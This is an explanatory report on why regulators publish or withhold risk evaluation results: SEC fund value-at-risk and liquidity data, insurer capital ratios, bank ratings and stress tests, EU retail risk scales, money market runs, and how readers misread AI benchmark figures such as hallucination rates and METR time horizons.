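# Public versus regulator-only disclosure of sensitive risk evaluation results

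## What are risk evaluation results, and who gets to see them?

A risk evaluation result is a number or finding, produced by a defined test or formula, about how risky an institution, an investment fund or an artificial intelligence (AI) model is. Financial regulators have collected such results from banks, insurers and funds for decades, and governments have begun to collect them from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Regulators publish some of these results. Others fall under regulator-only disclosure, in which the institution reports the result to a public authority that keeps it confidential.

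The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates US investment funds, limits the risk that a fund may take on through derivatives, which are contracts such as futures and swaps whose value depends on some other asset. Under its rule (SEC, 2020), a fund that makes more than limited use of derivatives must check its value at risk (VaR), an estimate of how much it could lose, at least once a day. The fund reports the median of each month's daily figures on Form N-PORT, which also lists its holdings. The SEC does not publish the VaR figure, but it does publish the holdings for one month in every three, and anyone can download them in bulk from its *Form N-PORT Data Sets*, which start with the last quarter of 2019. A shareholder can therefore look up almost every bond, share and swap that the fund owns, but not the fund's own estimate of what they might lose together.

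### The main kinds of result

Value at risk (VaR) is the loss a portfolio is not expected to exceed over a set period at a set confidence level. *Risk reporting requirement poses riddles for risk managers as August deadline approaches* (Shari, 2022) describes the SEC's settings as 99% confidence, 20 trading days and at least three years of past market data. Suppose a fund with $100 million in net assets calculates a VaR of $12 million. According to its model, the chance of losing more than $12 million over the next 20 trading days is 1%. In symbols, if L is the loss over the period, VaR is the smallest amount v for which P(L > v) ≤ 0.01. VaR does not measure how large losses beyond v could be.

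Most funds must keep their VaR below 200% of the VaR of a reference portfolio, often a market index. If an index portfolio of the same size has a VaR of $8 million, the fund's VaR of $12 million gives it a VaR ratio of 150%, which is within the limit. Where no reference portfolio is suitable, the usual cap is 20% of net assets. Funds also count their backtesting exceptions, the days on which they lost more than their model's one-day VaR. At 99% confidence, a sound model should produce an exception on about 1% of trading days, or roughly 2.5 a year. Many more or many fewer could point to a fault in the model.

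A stress test estimates an institution's losses and remaining capital in a hypothetical crisis, such as a deep recession with a collapse in house prices. Unlike VaR, it does not assign a probability to those losses. If a bank starts with capital equal to 12% of its risk-weighted assets (its loans and investments, with the riskier ones counted more heavily) and the crisis would lower that ratio by three percentage points, the stress test result is 9%.

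A capital ratio compares an institution's financial cushion with the risks it runs. For US insurers the main one is the risk-based capital (RBC) ratio, which divides the insurer's adjusted capital by the capital level at which regulators may act. An insurer with $600 million of adjusted capital and a level of $150 million has a ratio of 400%. For property and casualty insurers, the California Insurance Code calculates that level with a formula that covers asset risk, credit risk, underwriting risk and other business risks. The formula may adjust for covariance, the degree to which those risks tend to cause losses at the same time. State regulators draft common rules through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). The NAIC's *Risk-Based Capital (RBC) for Insurers Model Act* (2012) sets four stages of intervention based on the ratio, from a "company action level" up to "mandatory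 control".

After inspecting a US bank, examiners rate it from 1 (soundest) to 5 (weakest), both overall and on components such as management and liquidity. The ratings and the findings behind them are confidential supervisory information, which the law forbids banks and officials from publishing.

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could help cause serious harm, for example with biological weapons or cyberattacks. If a model completes 10 of 40 simulated break-ins to computer networks, it scores 25%. That score is harder to interpret than a bank's capital ratio, because it depends on how many attempts the testers allowed, which software tools they supplied and how hard they tried to draw out the model's best performance. Developers often use the score to judge, for example, whether the model has crossed a danger threshold they set beforehand.

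### Inputs, method, result and response

The question of whether a risk figure is "public" covers four things that regulators can publish or withhold separately. The inputs are the data used to calculate the result or, for an AI model, the access needed to rerun the test. The method is the formula, model or test procedure. The result is the number or finding. The response is whatever the regulator does about the result, from a phone call to a takeover.

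Most of the inputs to a fund's VaR are public. The method is public only in outline, because the SEC published the confidence level and time horizon but lets each fund choose its own model. The result is confidential. A fund that stays over its limit for five business days has one more business day to file a notice on Form N-RN, giving its VaR for each day of the breach. The SEC keeps these notices confidential too, partly because it fears that investors would withdraw their money if they learned of the breach. It expects its staff to discuss with the fund how it will get back under the limit.

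What outsiders can learn depends on which parts of an evaluation are disclosed. If they have the inputs and the method, they can attempt recomputation, which means working out a withheld result exactly or roughly. If they have only the result, they cannot judge its quality without the method. Sometimes they can infer the result from the response alone. For example, when a regulator publicly orders a bank to raise capital, outsiders can guess that the examiners' rating was poor.

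The SEC treats only some of the risk figures on Form N-PORT as sensitive. Funds with substantial bond holdings must report how much their portfolio would gain or lose if interest rates moved by one basis point (a hundredth of a percentage point) and by a full percentage point. They report a similar figure for credit spreads, the extra interest that riskier borrowers pay. The instructions to the SEC's *Form N-PORT* list the items that the agency withholds. The list includes VaR but not these interest-rate and credit figures, so the SEC publishes those figures with the holdings.

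### From everyone to the regulator alone

The widest audience is the general public, since anyone can read a fund's quarterly holdings. Securities law also requires companies that sell securities to disclose facts that matter to buyers. These disclosures usually reach the public too, because the filings of listed companies and public funds are open. For example, certain existing funds that aim for more than twice the daily return of an index, or of its inverse, are exempt from the SEC's VaR limit, but the SEC requires them to tell investors so in the prospectus.

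A narrower group of outside reviewers sees the results but is bound to secrecy. It includes auditors, consultants and, in AI, testing organisations that sign confidentiality agreements in return for access to a model. Data vendors also belong to this group. In *Form N-PORT Reporting* (2026), a proposal to change the form, the SEC notes that funds may rely on third parties for liquidity data, derivatives data and risk metrics. Several private firms may therefore handle a "regulator-only" figure before the regulator receives it.

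Some reports go only to the authorities. Advisers to hedge funds and other private funds file Form PF confidentially with the SEC and in some cases share it with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. According to HedgeCo.Net's *The SEC and CFTC Pushed Amended Form PF Compliance to July 1* (2026), the industry has objected to an expanded version of the form over the security of information about its strategies. Confidential reporting carries this risk even when the regulator never publishes anything, because someone could steal the data it collects. Other results are not routinely reported even to regulators. Funds under the derivatives rule must keep the results of their portfolio stress tests for five years, in records that SEC staff can use to check compliance, but Form N-PORT has no line for reporting them.

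Confidentiality rules also differ in whom they bind. The confidentiality instruction on Form N-PORT states what the SEC intends to do with the data but does not bar the fund from disclosing it. Some insurance laws restrict both regulators and companies. Rhode Island General Laws' *Confidentiality — Prohibition on announcements — Prohibition on use in ratemaking* requires the state's insurance commissioner to keep risk-based capital (RBC) reports confidential, except for information that must appear in the public annual statement, and also restricts announcements by the industry. Vermont's equivalent, reproduced in FindLaw's *Confidentiality and prohibition on announcements*, carries a penalty of up to $500. It lets the commissioner permit an insurer to respond to a material misstatement by an unrelated party, but only to rebut that misstatement. The scope of such bans is still unsettled.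 In August 2026, ThinkAdvisor's *Regulators Save Annuity Buyer Access to Issuer Risk-Based Capital Scores* reported that an NAIC document could have stopped insurers from mentioning their RBC ratios in earnings presentations. The language regulators approved lets insurers disclose the ratios, though some states still limit what insurers can say.

### Partial disclosure

Between full publication and full secrecy there are several compromises, and Form N-PORT contains most of them.

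Funds' holdings become public only after a delay. Under the rules in force, a fund files its three monthly reports within 60 days of the end of its fiscal quarter, and only the third month's report becomes public. If the quarter ends on 31 March, the March holdings may not appear until 30 May, and the June holdings may not appear until 29 August. On 28 August, the newest public list could therefore be 150 days old. In 2024 the SEC decided to publish every month's holdings, but it has postponed that change until November 2027. Its February 2026 proposal would drop the change and keep publication quarterly, to make it harder for outsiders to infer a fund's strategy and trade against it. No final rule had followed by the end of November 2026, when the law firm Dechert's *Hurtling Into 2027* (2026) listed one completed rule among the 18 SEC initiatives for funds and managers that it was tracking.

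Before publishing a fund's Form N-PORT, the SEC redacts (removes) the fund's "miscellaneous securities", its liquidity classifications and the deltas of its options. An option's delta measures how far its price moves when the price of the underlying asset moves. The deltas would be especially useful to an outsider trying to estimate the fund's value at risk (VaR).

Aggregating or anonymising results hides whose they are but leaves the other information visible. The SEC promises confidentiality only for data "identifiable to any particular fund or adviser", so it can publish totals and averages. Removing names doesn't always hide a fund's identity, since most professionals would recognise the largest fund in a table of unnamed funds with their VaR and total assets.

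### Five cases compared

The table shows what the public can see in five areas. The entries marked "Partly" vary considerably, especially for AI, where developers' practices differ and the reporting laws are new.

| | Inputs | Method | Result | Regulator's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fund VaR | Mostly: holdings for one month in three, with some items removed | Partly: the SEC's settings, but not each fund's model | No | Mostly no: breach notices are confidential |
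| Insurers' RBC ratios | Mostly: public annual statements | Yes: a standard formula | In effect yes: the annual statement contains both parts of the ratio, though the RBC report is confidential | Mostly no: capital plans and corrective orders are confidential |
| Bank examination ratings | Partly: financial reports, but not examiners' files | Partly: published criteria, applied with judgement | No | Partly: formal enforcement orders, but not informal demands |
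| Bank stress tests | Partly: balance sheets, but not detailed loan data | Partly: the scenarios, and a growing share of the models | Yes, bank by bank | Yes: each large bank's capital requirement |
| AI dangerous-capability evaluations | Partly: anyone can test an open model, but not an unreleased one | Partly: some tests are public, and the most sensitive are not | Partly: often summaries or redacted reports | Mostly no |

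Bank stress tests and fund VaR are both partly secret, but the secrecy guards against different dangers. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, publishes each large bank's stress test result but for years withheld many details of its models so that banks could not tailor their portfolios to the test. The SEC withholds a fund's VaR but leaves its holdings public.

Some reasons for secrecy have nothing to do with how well the public understands the figures. A poor bank rating might start a run, in which depositors rush to withdraw their money and cause the failure they feared. A detailed account of how an AI model helped a tester plan an attack might help a real attacker. The Rhode Island statute describes RBC reports as information that might damage an insurer if its competitors had it. The Investment Company Institute's *Millions of Investors Could Feel Unintended Consequences of Upcoming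 SEC Reporting Rules* (2026), the fund lobby's case against monthly publication, argues that traders would use the extra data to buy ahead of a fund that is still building a position. This argument is about the inputs, and it would apply even if every reader understood them perfectly.

The disputes in all five areas raise two other questions, whether the public would misread the result and whether experts could obtain it anyway. The SEC answered yes to both when it decided to withhold VaR. If experts can work out the figure, secrecy keeps it only from everyone else. That could protect ordinary investors or put them at a disadvantage, depending on how badly they would misread it.

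## Why does the US Securities and Exchange Commission withhold funds' risk figures?

Section 45(a) of the Investment Company Act of 1940, the main statute on US investment funds, makes the information in funds' filed reports public by default. The SEC may withhold an item only if it finds publication "neither necessary nor appropriate in the public interest or for the protection of investors", in the words of its 2020 rule on derivatives. The SEC gives its reasons for withholding information in the long explanations it issues with each rule.

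The SEC makes most of its case for withholding funds' risk figures in two rules, a 2018 rule on how quickly funds can sell what they own and the 2020 derivatives rule. In 2018 it repealed a publication requirement it had adopted less than two years earlier, and in 2020 it withheld figures it had proposed to publish. Both times it acted after fund managers warned that the public would misread the numbers.

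### The liquidity totals that no fund published

Shareholders in a mutual fund can ask for their money back on any business day, so a fund whose assets are slow to sell may struggle to pay them. In October 2016 the SEC adopted a rule that requires mutual funds and exchange-traded funds to sort their investments into four categories, or "buckets": highly liquid, moderately liquid, less liquid and illiquid. The category depends on how many days the fund reasonably expects it would take to turn the investment into cash without significantly changing its market value. For a highly liquid investment, the limit is three business days. The less liquid and illiquid categories depend instead on how long the sale itself would take.

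Under the 2016 rules, funds would tell the SEC, in confidence, which liquidity category they had given to each investment. The public would have seen only the total percentage in each category, published with the fund's quarterly holdings. For example, a fund might have disclosed that 70% of its investments were highly liquid, 15% moderately liquid, 10% less liquid and 5% illiquid.

No fund ever filed the public totals, because the SEC dropped them before the first filings with liquidity data were due in July 2019. Industry groups wrote to the SEC in 2017 to object, and in February 2018 the agency postponed the classification requirements by six months. It proposed dropping the totals in March and did so later that year in *Investment Company Liquidity Disclosure* (2018). The SEC kept the confidential reports on each investment but replaced the totals with a requirement that funds describe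 in a shareholder report how well their management of liquidity risk had worked over the year. It expected this requirement to cost the industry about $18 million at the start and $9 million a year after that.

Fund managers had three complaints about the totals. They called the categories subjective, because each fund decides how large a sale to assume and how big a price change counts as significant. If one fund assumes it will sell $1 million of a bond and another assumes $50 million, they may put the same bond in different categories. Managers also said the totals lacked context, since Form N-PORT would not include an explanation of these choices or of how the fund handled its liquidity risk. And they objected to showing one risk in isolation, which might lead investors to worry about liquidity and neglect risks that mattered more to their returns.

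The SEC largely agreed and raised further concerns. It thought percentages might suggest a precision and uniformity that the categories lacked, leading investors to mistake judgements for measurements. It also feared that if investors compared funds by these totals, managers would have a reason to classify doubtful assets as liquid. Finally, funds might crowd into assets that they expected investors or regulators to regard as liquid. Their portfolios would then become more alike, and in a crisis many funds might try to sell the same assets at once.

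The worries about incentives and crowding would remain even if every investor understood the four categories, because a manager might still make the figures look better or buy what other funds buy. These worries would also apply to many other published measures of risk, so if they were decisive, they would justify far more secrecy than the SEC practises.

The SEC did not accept every warning that disclosure would confuse investors. The 2018 rule also required funds to publish, once a quarter, any cash they did not report elsewhere on Form N-PORT. Some managers warned that investors would mistake this figure for everything a fund had available to pay departing shareholders, and one trade group asked the SEC to keep it confidential. The SEC refused, saying that the item's title made its scope clear and that funds could add an explanatory note. By contrast, it believed that a fair explanation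 of the liquidity categories would have to cover models, methods and assumptions, and would be too long for the form.

### The objection that nobody had tested investors

Only a few of the 24 comment letters on the 2018 proposal defended the public totals. Two of these came from Better Markets and the Americans for Financial Reform Education Fund, which campaign for stricter financial regulation. Better Markets accepted that the classifications involved judgement, but replied that all of finance does and that the 2016 rule had deliberately allowed for it. It thought the totals were easy to understand because they showed what shares of a portfolio were easier or harder to sell. It also expected professional analysts to study the figures for investors who did not want to. Americans for Financial Reform pointed out that the SEC was replacing numbers with a written description, which is even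 more subjective.

Better Markets' most damaging criticism was that the SEC had no empirical basis for its conclusions about whether the classification data would confuse investors or be useful to them, because it had not tested the data on any investors.

The SEC replied that it did not object to subjective judgement, and even wanted some in the confidential reports, but worried that a percentage alone would hide that judgement from the reader. It acknowledged that "qualitative concerns" necessarily informed its assessment, because no fund had yet filed any classifications. Without those filings, it could not measure how much similar funds' totals would differ. But it also did no investor testing, which didn't require real filings. It could have shown people made-up totals for two funds and asked which was riskier, and why.

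The SEC also conceded in a footnote that even if the totals were a poor guide to differences between funds, they might have shown how a single fund's liquidity changed over time, provided the fund kept classifying its investments the same way. For example, shareholders could have seen a fund's illiquid share rise from 3% to 12% in a year.

Each fund's classifications remain confidential, though the agency promised to reconsider. Its staff would wait for at least a full year of data from large and small funds, then advise on whether to publish the classifications. They would also consider a periodic industry-wide report that didn't name funds. The Investment Company Institute objected even to that report, arguing that industry totals would rest on the same subjective judgements.

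### Derivatives: what the SEC proposed and what it withheld

The SEC made a similar reversal on the derivatives rule, this time before adopting it. In November 2019 the agency proposed to collect several new risk figures on Form N-PORT and publish all of them. Many commenters objected to the publication, though almost no one objected to giving the figures to the SEC, and in 2020 the agency changed its plans.

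| Item | 2019 proposal | 2020 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Median daily VaR for the month, and its ratio to the reference portfolio's VaR | Public | Confidential |
| Highest daily VaR for the month | Public | Dropped |
| Name of the reference index | Public | Public |
| Number of backtesting exceptions | Public | Confidential |
| Derivatives exposure | Public, for all funds | Confidential, and only for light users of derivatives |
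| VaR breaches, on Form N-RN | Confidential | Confidential |

The SEC dropped the highest daily VaR because a single day could be an outlier, and the median better shows how a fund normally uses derivatives. It kept the reference index public because nobody objected and investors can use it to judge the fund's performance.

Backtesting exceptions are easy to misunderstand because even a sound model should produce about 2.5 of them a year. Commenters feared that investors would take an exception as a sign that the fund had broken its leverage limit. The SEC noted their concerns and added that the count had the narrow purpose of helping its staff check whether a fund's model was adequate.

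Simple probability supports the decision better than the commenters' argument does. If a model is sound and each of 250 trading days in a year has an independent 1% chance of an exception, the chance of no exceptions all year is 0.99^250, or about 8%, and the chance of five or more is about 11%. Funds with equally sound models could therefore look flawless or careless by luck. The published figures would have been even less informative, because funds report exceptions by month and the public would have seen only one month in three. In a month of 21 trading days, a sound model has an 81% chance of showing no exceptions. A bad model that produces twice as many exceptions as it should would still show none in about two months out of three. SEC staff receive all 12 months of reports and can add up the exceptions.

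Derivatives exposure has a different defect. Funds calculate it on a gross basis, adding up the face value of their contracts without subtracting bets on a fall from bets on a rise. A fund with $4 million of contracts that gain when share prices rise and $4 million that gain when they fall could report an exposure of $8 million, even though the two positions largely cancel out. The total also does not show whether the fund is using derivatives to take risk or to reduce it. Several commenters warned that investors and analysts would overestimate how risky some funds were, and the SEC agreed that the figure could not show the derivatives' purpose.

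The SEC therefore excused most funds from reporting the total. It kept the requirement for light users, which are exempt from the VaR limit if their exposure is no more than 10% of net assets. SEC staff need the figure to check that these funds qualify. The funds must also report how many business days they spent above 10% after a five-day grace period. The SEC decided not to publish the light users' figures for a new reason. If only light users had a published exposure figure, investors might think them riskier than heavy users. This concern is reasonable, but the SEC created the problem by excusing heavy users from reporting.

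Breaches of the VaR limit were the only item the SEC had always meant to keep confidential. It believed that shareholders who learned of a breach might wrongly assume that the fund had suffered large losses or was about to, and withdraw their money. The fund might then have to sell assets at poor prices to pay them, at the expense of the shareholders who stayed. No commenter opposed keeping breaches confidential, but one worried that funds would sell assets hastily to avoid filing even a confidential notice. The SEC replied that a fire sale for that purpose would violate the rule.

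The case for secrecy is stronger for breaches than for backtesting or exposure, because publishing a breach could do harm even if nobody misread the notice. An investor who knows a breach is minor may still leave if other shareholders seem likely to panic, since those who leave first avoid the cost of later sales. Outsiders would also struggle to discover a breach in time to act on it, because holdings are published weeks or months later and a breach of five or six days barely changes a monthly median.

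### The two-part argument about VaR

Commenters told the SEC that VaR is complex and that funds' models differ. These differences matter most to someone comparing funds. Two funds with identical $100 million portfolios might report VaRs of $9 million and $12 million because one model uses three calm years of market data and the other's data includes a crash. An investor could easily conclude that the first fund was safer. Some commenters added that publishing VaR would reveal proprietary information about a fund's risk management. One expected funds to choose methods that made them look less risky, a perverse incentive that had also worried the SEC in 2018.

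The SEC recognised that publishing the VaR figure could help people compare funds that follow similar strategies but run different levels of risk, but it withheld the figure for two main reasons. First, many investors may lack the expertise or experience to understand VaR and could misinterpret it, especially when they compare funds. Second, sophisticated investors, who are less likely to misinterpret it, can analyse the published holdings "to roughly estimate a fund's VaR".

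The argument fits the wording of section 45(a), because publication is not necessary if experts can work out the figure themselves, and not appropriate if everyone else would misread it. But each part depends on a factual claim. Surveys and experiments can investigate whether ordinary investors would misread VaR, and the value of an expert's estimate depends on how rough it is.

The argument also divides the public too sharply into experts and everyone else. A financial adviser or journalist may understand what a VaR of 12% means but lack the market data and software to calculate one. Experts can also publish their estimates. If a data company did this for every large fund, ordinary investors would see the kind of number the SEC wanted to protect them from, and it would be less accurate than the fund's own.

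### How often the public sees the holdings

The SEC made this argument when the public saw funds' holdings once a quarter. In August 2024 it adopted the change to monthly publication, which it said would triple the Form N-PORT data available to investors each year and help them monitor their funds. The change would also have tripled the number of dates for which an outsider could estimate a fund's VaR.

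In October 2024 the Registered Funds Association, an industry group, asked a federal appeals court to review the new rules. It argued that holdings can reveal an actively managed fund's research, and that more frequent disclosure would force such funds to "publicize their strategies for free" (quoted by the law firm Ropes & Gray, 2026). In January 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to consider postponing rules that had not yet taken effect, and that April the SEC postponed monthly publication. The court proceedings are on hold while the SEC reconsiders the rules.

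In February 2026 the SEC proposed a return to quarterly publication, which it presented as a protection for shareholders, citing advances in technology (SEC, 2026). A few days earlier, the Investment Company Institute had said that artificial intelligence and machine learning help fast traders find patterns in a fund's portfolio. According to the institute, research shows that the price of a newly disclosed holding can rise nearly twice as fast as the prices of comparable shares.

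Under the SEC proposal, the public would go back to quarterly data, but the SEC would receive its own data sooner than it does now. A fund whose quarter ends on 31 March currently has until 30 May to file its January report. The proposal would give it 45 days from the end of each month, so the January report, which the public would still never see, would be due in mid-March.

The SEC has not adopted the proposal. The comment period closed on 24 April 2026, and the SEC's *Regulatory Flexibility Agenda* (2026), published in August, still listed the amendments as a proposed rule with no date for a final decision. Dechert counted one completed rule at the end of November, which was probably the new definition of small funds and advisers that the SEC (2026) had adopted on 4 November. Quarterly publication remains in force, and monthly publication will begin in November 2027 unless the SEC acts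 first.

Less frequent holdings data weakens the second half of the VaR argument, because outsiders can estimate a portfolio's risk only for the dates on which its holdings are published. For example, a fund might have a VaR that is 110% of its reference portfolio's at the end of March, add derivatives that raise the ratio to 180% in April and May, and remove them before the end of June. The SEC would see the high figures for April and May. With monthly publication, an outsider could detect the change from the April and May holdings, but only after 60 days. With quarterly publication, the outsider would see only the March and June holdings, which are similar, and would have no sign of the change.

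Quarterly publication would leave outsiders no worse off than the SEC assumed in 2020, when holdings were already published quarterly. The VaR figures in the 2019 proposal would not have exposed this fund either, because they too would have been public for only one month in three. The problem is that the SEC defended the secrecy of VaR in 2020 partly by arguing that experts could learn enough from the holdings, but in 2026 it wants to publish holdings less often than the 2024 rules require so that experts learn less from them. The SEC also proposes to narrow the portfolio-level risk measures that funds report on Form N-PORT, though it does not expect this to significantly affect the public's ability to assess a fund.

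The two positions are compatible for a fund that trades slowly, since a quarterly list of holdings can give a fair idea of its risk without revealing each purchase as it happens. They are harder to reconcile for a fund that holds many futures and options, which can expire or be sold within weeks. The VaR limit exists mainly for such funds, whose current risk is least likely to match an old list of holdings.

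## Do people misread published risk figures?

The SEC withholds funds' value at risk (VaR) partly because it believes many investors would misread it. That concern can cover three problems. Investors may misunderstand what a number measures, for example by taking a VaR of 12% as the most a fund can lose. They may compare numbers that are not comparable, such as the VaRs of two funds whose models use different years of market data. Or they may read a number correctly and respond in a way that makes sense for each of them but harms them all, as when shareholders see that a fund is short of cash and rush to withdraw before it runs out.

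People misread a published risk figure only when they misunderstand it or compare it with figures calculated differently. A better explanation may correct the misunderstanding, and a common method of calculation can make the figures comparable. Neither will stop a rush to withdraw, because the people leaving have understood the figure, and a clearer one might make them leave sooner.

### Europe's seven-point risk scale

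The best evidence on ordinary investors comes from the European Union, where they see a simplified version of what the SEC withholds. UCITS, the EU's standard type of retail fund, had to give buyers a short document with a risk score from 1 (lowest) to 7. EU law later required a similar score for PRIIPs (packaged retail and insurance-based investment products), a wider group that includes structured deposits. For most PRIIPs, the market-risk part of the score is one of seven classes, calculated from a VaR at 97.5% confidence using a standard formula.

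*Consumer testing study of the possible new format and content* (London Economics, 2015) reports a large test of possible designs that the European Commission commissioned before the PRIIPs rules took effect. London Economics, a consultancy, and the polling firm Ipsos ran two rounds of online surveys, each with 7,500 people in ten countries. All participants made or shared their household's financial decisions. In the first round, the researchers randomly assigned them one of three ways of showing risk: a horizontal seven-point scale like the one for UCITS, a vertical five-point scale like an energy label, or a set of five-point scales that showed market, credit and liquidity risk as well as overall risk. Participants answered some questions about a single product and others that compared two.

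| Question | Seven-point scale | Vertical scale | Separate scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this product's risk high, medium or low? | 74% right, 16% wrong | 73% right, 19% wrong | 58% right, 29% wrong |
| Which product has the higher risk in general? | 74% right, 18% wrong | 66% right, 25% wrong | 63% right, 29% wrong |
| Which has the higher risk that its manufacturer cannot pay? | 39% right, 46% wrong | 36% right, 50% wrong | 45% right, 42% wrong |

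Most people could use the simple scale, but almost one in five picked the wrong product as the riskier one. The remaining participants gave no answer. The scores were comparable, so those who chose wrongly had misunderstood them rather than made a false comparison.

The first question makes misreading look slightly more common than it is. Of the people who saw an insurance product rated 2 out of 5 on the separate scales, only 34% gave the official answer, that its risk was low. Many called it medium, which was not obviously wrong. The comparison between two products is a fairer test because it doesn't depend on where "low" ends and "medium" begins.

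The Investment Association's *Discussion Paper on Key Information Documents*, a response from the UK fund managers' trade body, had objected to a single score, arguing that adding market, credit and liquidity risk together would hide the risk that mattered most to a particular investor. The test partly supports this, since separate scales helped people identify credit risk, though almost as many still got it wrong as right. But the extra scales made people worse at judging overall risk, and London Economics recommended a single seven-point scale.

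Participants did much worse with probability, which a VaR expresses. Only 26% correctly identified which of two products had the more unpredictable returns, and nearly half chose the wrong one. Even with the most successful design, a "funnel of doubt" graph that showed the range of possible returns widening over time, only 32% were right. Other participants saw favourable, neutral and unfavourable scenarios without probabilities, and about three-quarters of them failed to recognise that they could not tell which was most likely. London Economics concluded that people were assuming their own probabilities.

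Financial knowledge helped less than the SEC's division between sophisticated and other investors might suggest. On the question about a single product's risk level, 78% of people with high financial literacy answered correctly, compared with 67% of the rest. However, the high-literacy group were members of the public, and the test included no separate group of professional analysts.

### A run by investors who understood the figure

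Money market funds invest in short-term debt and let investors withdraw their cash on any business day. "Prime" funds lend mainly to companies and banks. From October 2016, US prime funds had to publish their weekly liquid assets every day. This is the share of a fund's assets that it can turn into cash within a week. If the share fell below 30%, the fund could block withdrawals for up to ten business days (a "gate") or charge departing investors a fee of up to 2%.

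Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Liquidity Restrictions, Runs, and Central Bank Interventions*, studied these funds during the Covid-19 crisis. Between 9 and 20 March 2020, investors withdrew $96 billion from prime funds for institutions, about 30% of the funds' assets. In the month before the crisis, withdrawals had no clear relationship with weekly liquid assets. During the crisis, a fund whose liquid share was one percentage point lower had extra withdrawals of about 0.14% of its assets per day. A fund with a share 6.5 points lower (one standard deviation) lost an extra 0.9% a day, about a third of the average daily outflow.

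The effect also grew as funds approached the threshold, and was a third stronger for funds with a liquid share below 40% than for those above 50%. The asset manager BlackRock told clients the ratio had become an "amber flashing light".

A low liquid share might have alarmed investors even without the threat of gates, so Li and colleagues made two comparisons. The funds also published their daily liquid assets, the share they could turn into cash overnight, but no gate or fee depended on that figure, and it had no detectable effect on withdrawals. In the 2008 financial crisis, before the gates existed, prime funds suffered a run of similar size, but withdrawals did not speed up as their liquid share neared 30%. The first comparison is more useful for judging disclosure because both figures were public in 2020. In 2008 there were no gates and no daily publication, so the second comparison cannot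 separate the effect of gates from that of publication.

This response was harmful, but it was based on a correct reading of the figure. An investor in a fund at 33% could see that further withdrawals might push it below 30%, and leaving early cost almost nothing. Some investors may have overestimated the chance of a gate, since the one fund that fell below the threshold imposed neither a gate nor a fee. But a company that needed its cash to pay wages had good reason to avoid even a small chance of losing access to it. Retail investors also withdrew money from prime funds that March, but only professional investors withdrew more from the funds closest to the threshold.

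In 2023 the SEC addressed the incentive to run by removing the link between the threshold and the gates, but it still required funds to publish the figure daily. Li and colleagues leave open the possibility that daily publication made the run worse. Their evidence can't settle this because every prime fund had to publish, so there were no funds with gates but secret figures to compare them with.

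### What a 59% "hallucination rate" means

AI test results often use familiar phrases in a technical sense. In November 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a "hallucination rate" of 59% on AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge. Many readers would probably take this to mean 59 of every 100 answers were false.

The firm calculates the hallucination rate by dividing the number of wrong answers by the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly, including those it declined to answer. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, a high rate indicates overconfidence rather than ignorance. To get the share of all questions answered wrongly, multiply the hallucination rate by the share of questions the model didn't answer correctly. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, a hallucination rate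 of 59% applies only to the other 40, so the model answers about 24 wrongly and declines about 16.

The Decoder's figures from November 2025 allow the same calculation for two older models, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and xAI's Grok 4. The first row of the table uses the assumed accuracy of 60%.

| Per 100 questions | Right | "Hallucination rate" | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example with a 59% rate | 60 | 59% | 24 | 16 |
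| Gemini 3 Pro | 53 | 88% | 41 | 6 |
| Grok 4 | 39 | 64% | 39 | 22 |

Gemini 3 Pro gave about two more wrong answers per 100 questions than Grok 4 and 14 more right ones, but someone comparing only their hallucination rates would conclude that it was far less reliable. The rate has a narrower use, which is to show how often a model guesses when it can't answer correctly.

Readers may also wrongly compare "hallucination rates" from different tests. The software company Vectara publishes one that measures the share of a model's summaries that contain information missing from the original document. TechRepublic's *AI Models Least & Most Likely to Invent Information* gives Grok 4 a rate of 4.8% on that test. The same model therefore had published hallucination rates of 4.8% and 64%, and both could be correct because they measure different things. Nobody appears to have tested how many readers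 misunderstand either figure.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes a widely shared chart of the models' "time horizons". A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. METR estimates this by running the model on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and fitting the curve p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b log t)) to the results, where p is the probability of success and t is the human time.

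The most common error is to treat the time horizon as how long an AI system can work alone. *Time Horizon*, a page on the AI benchmark site CodeSOTA, defines it as how long an agent can work "before requiring human correction". METR rejects this reading in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page that carries its time-horizon chart. AI agents usually work several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a model with a 16-hour horizon might need only a few hours for a task that takes people 16.

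Other readers forget that a time horizon assumes a 50% success rate, or that it applies to a particular type of task. Marcus complained in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that excited readers had overlooked both points when a new Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, reached a horizon of about 16 hours in May 2026. A main author of the original time horizon paper had already listed such errors in a note for METR (2026) that January. The author warned that a horizon of X hours does not mean people can hand over every task shorter than X, because some work needs a success rate of 98% or more. Horizons for tasks that involve looking at a computer screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks.

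A 50% success rate can be an average over tasks a model always completes and tasks it always fails, rather than an even chance on each task. GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, meaning it was estimated to succeed half the time on tasks that take people that long. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A user would therefore learn little from the average about whether the model can do a particular task.

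Readers can also misread comparisons between models. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, twice that of the previous leader. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, so the apparent doubling could be partly noise. A METR author thinks it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

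Figures from different versions of the test are not comparable. When METR (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, although the models had not changed. The measured ratio between GPT-5 and the GPT-4 version with the larger fall grew to about 3.6 times its previous value (1.55 / 0.43). In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a modelling mistake had cut its horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

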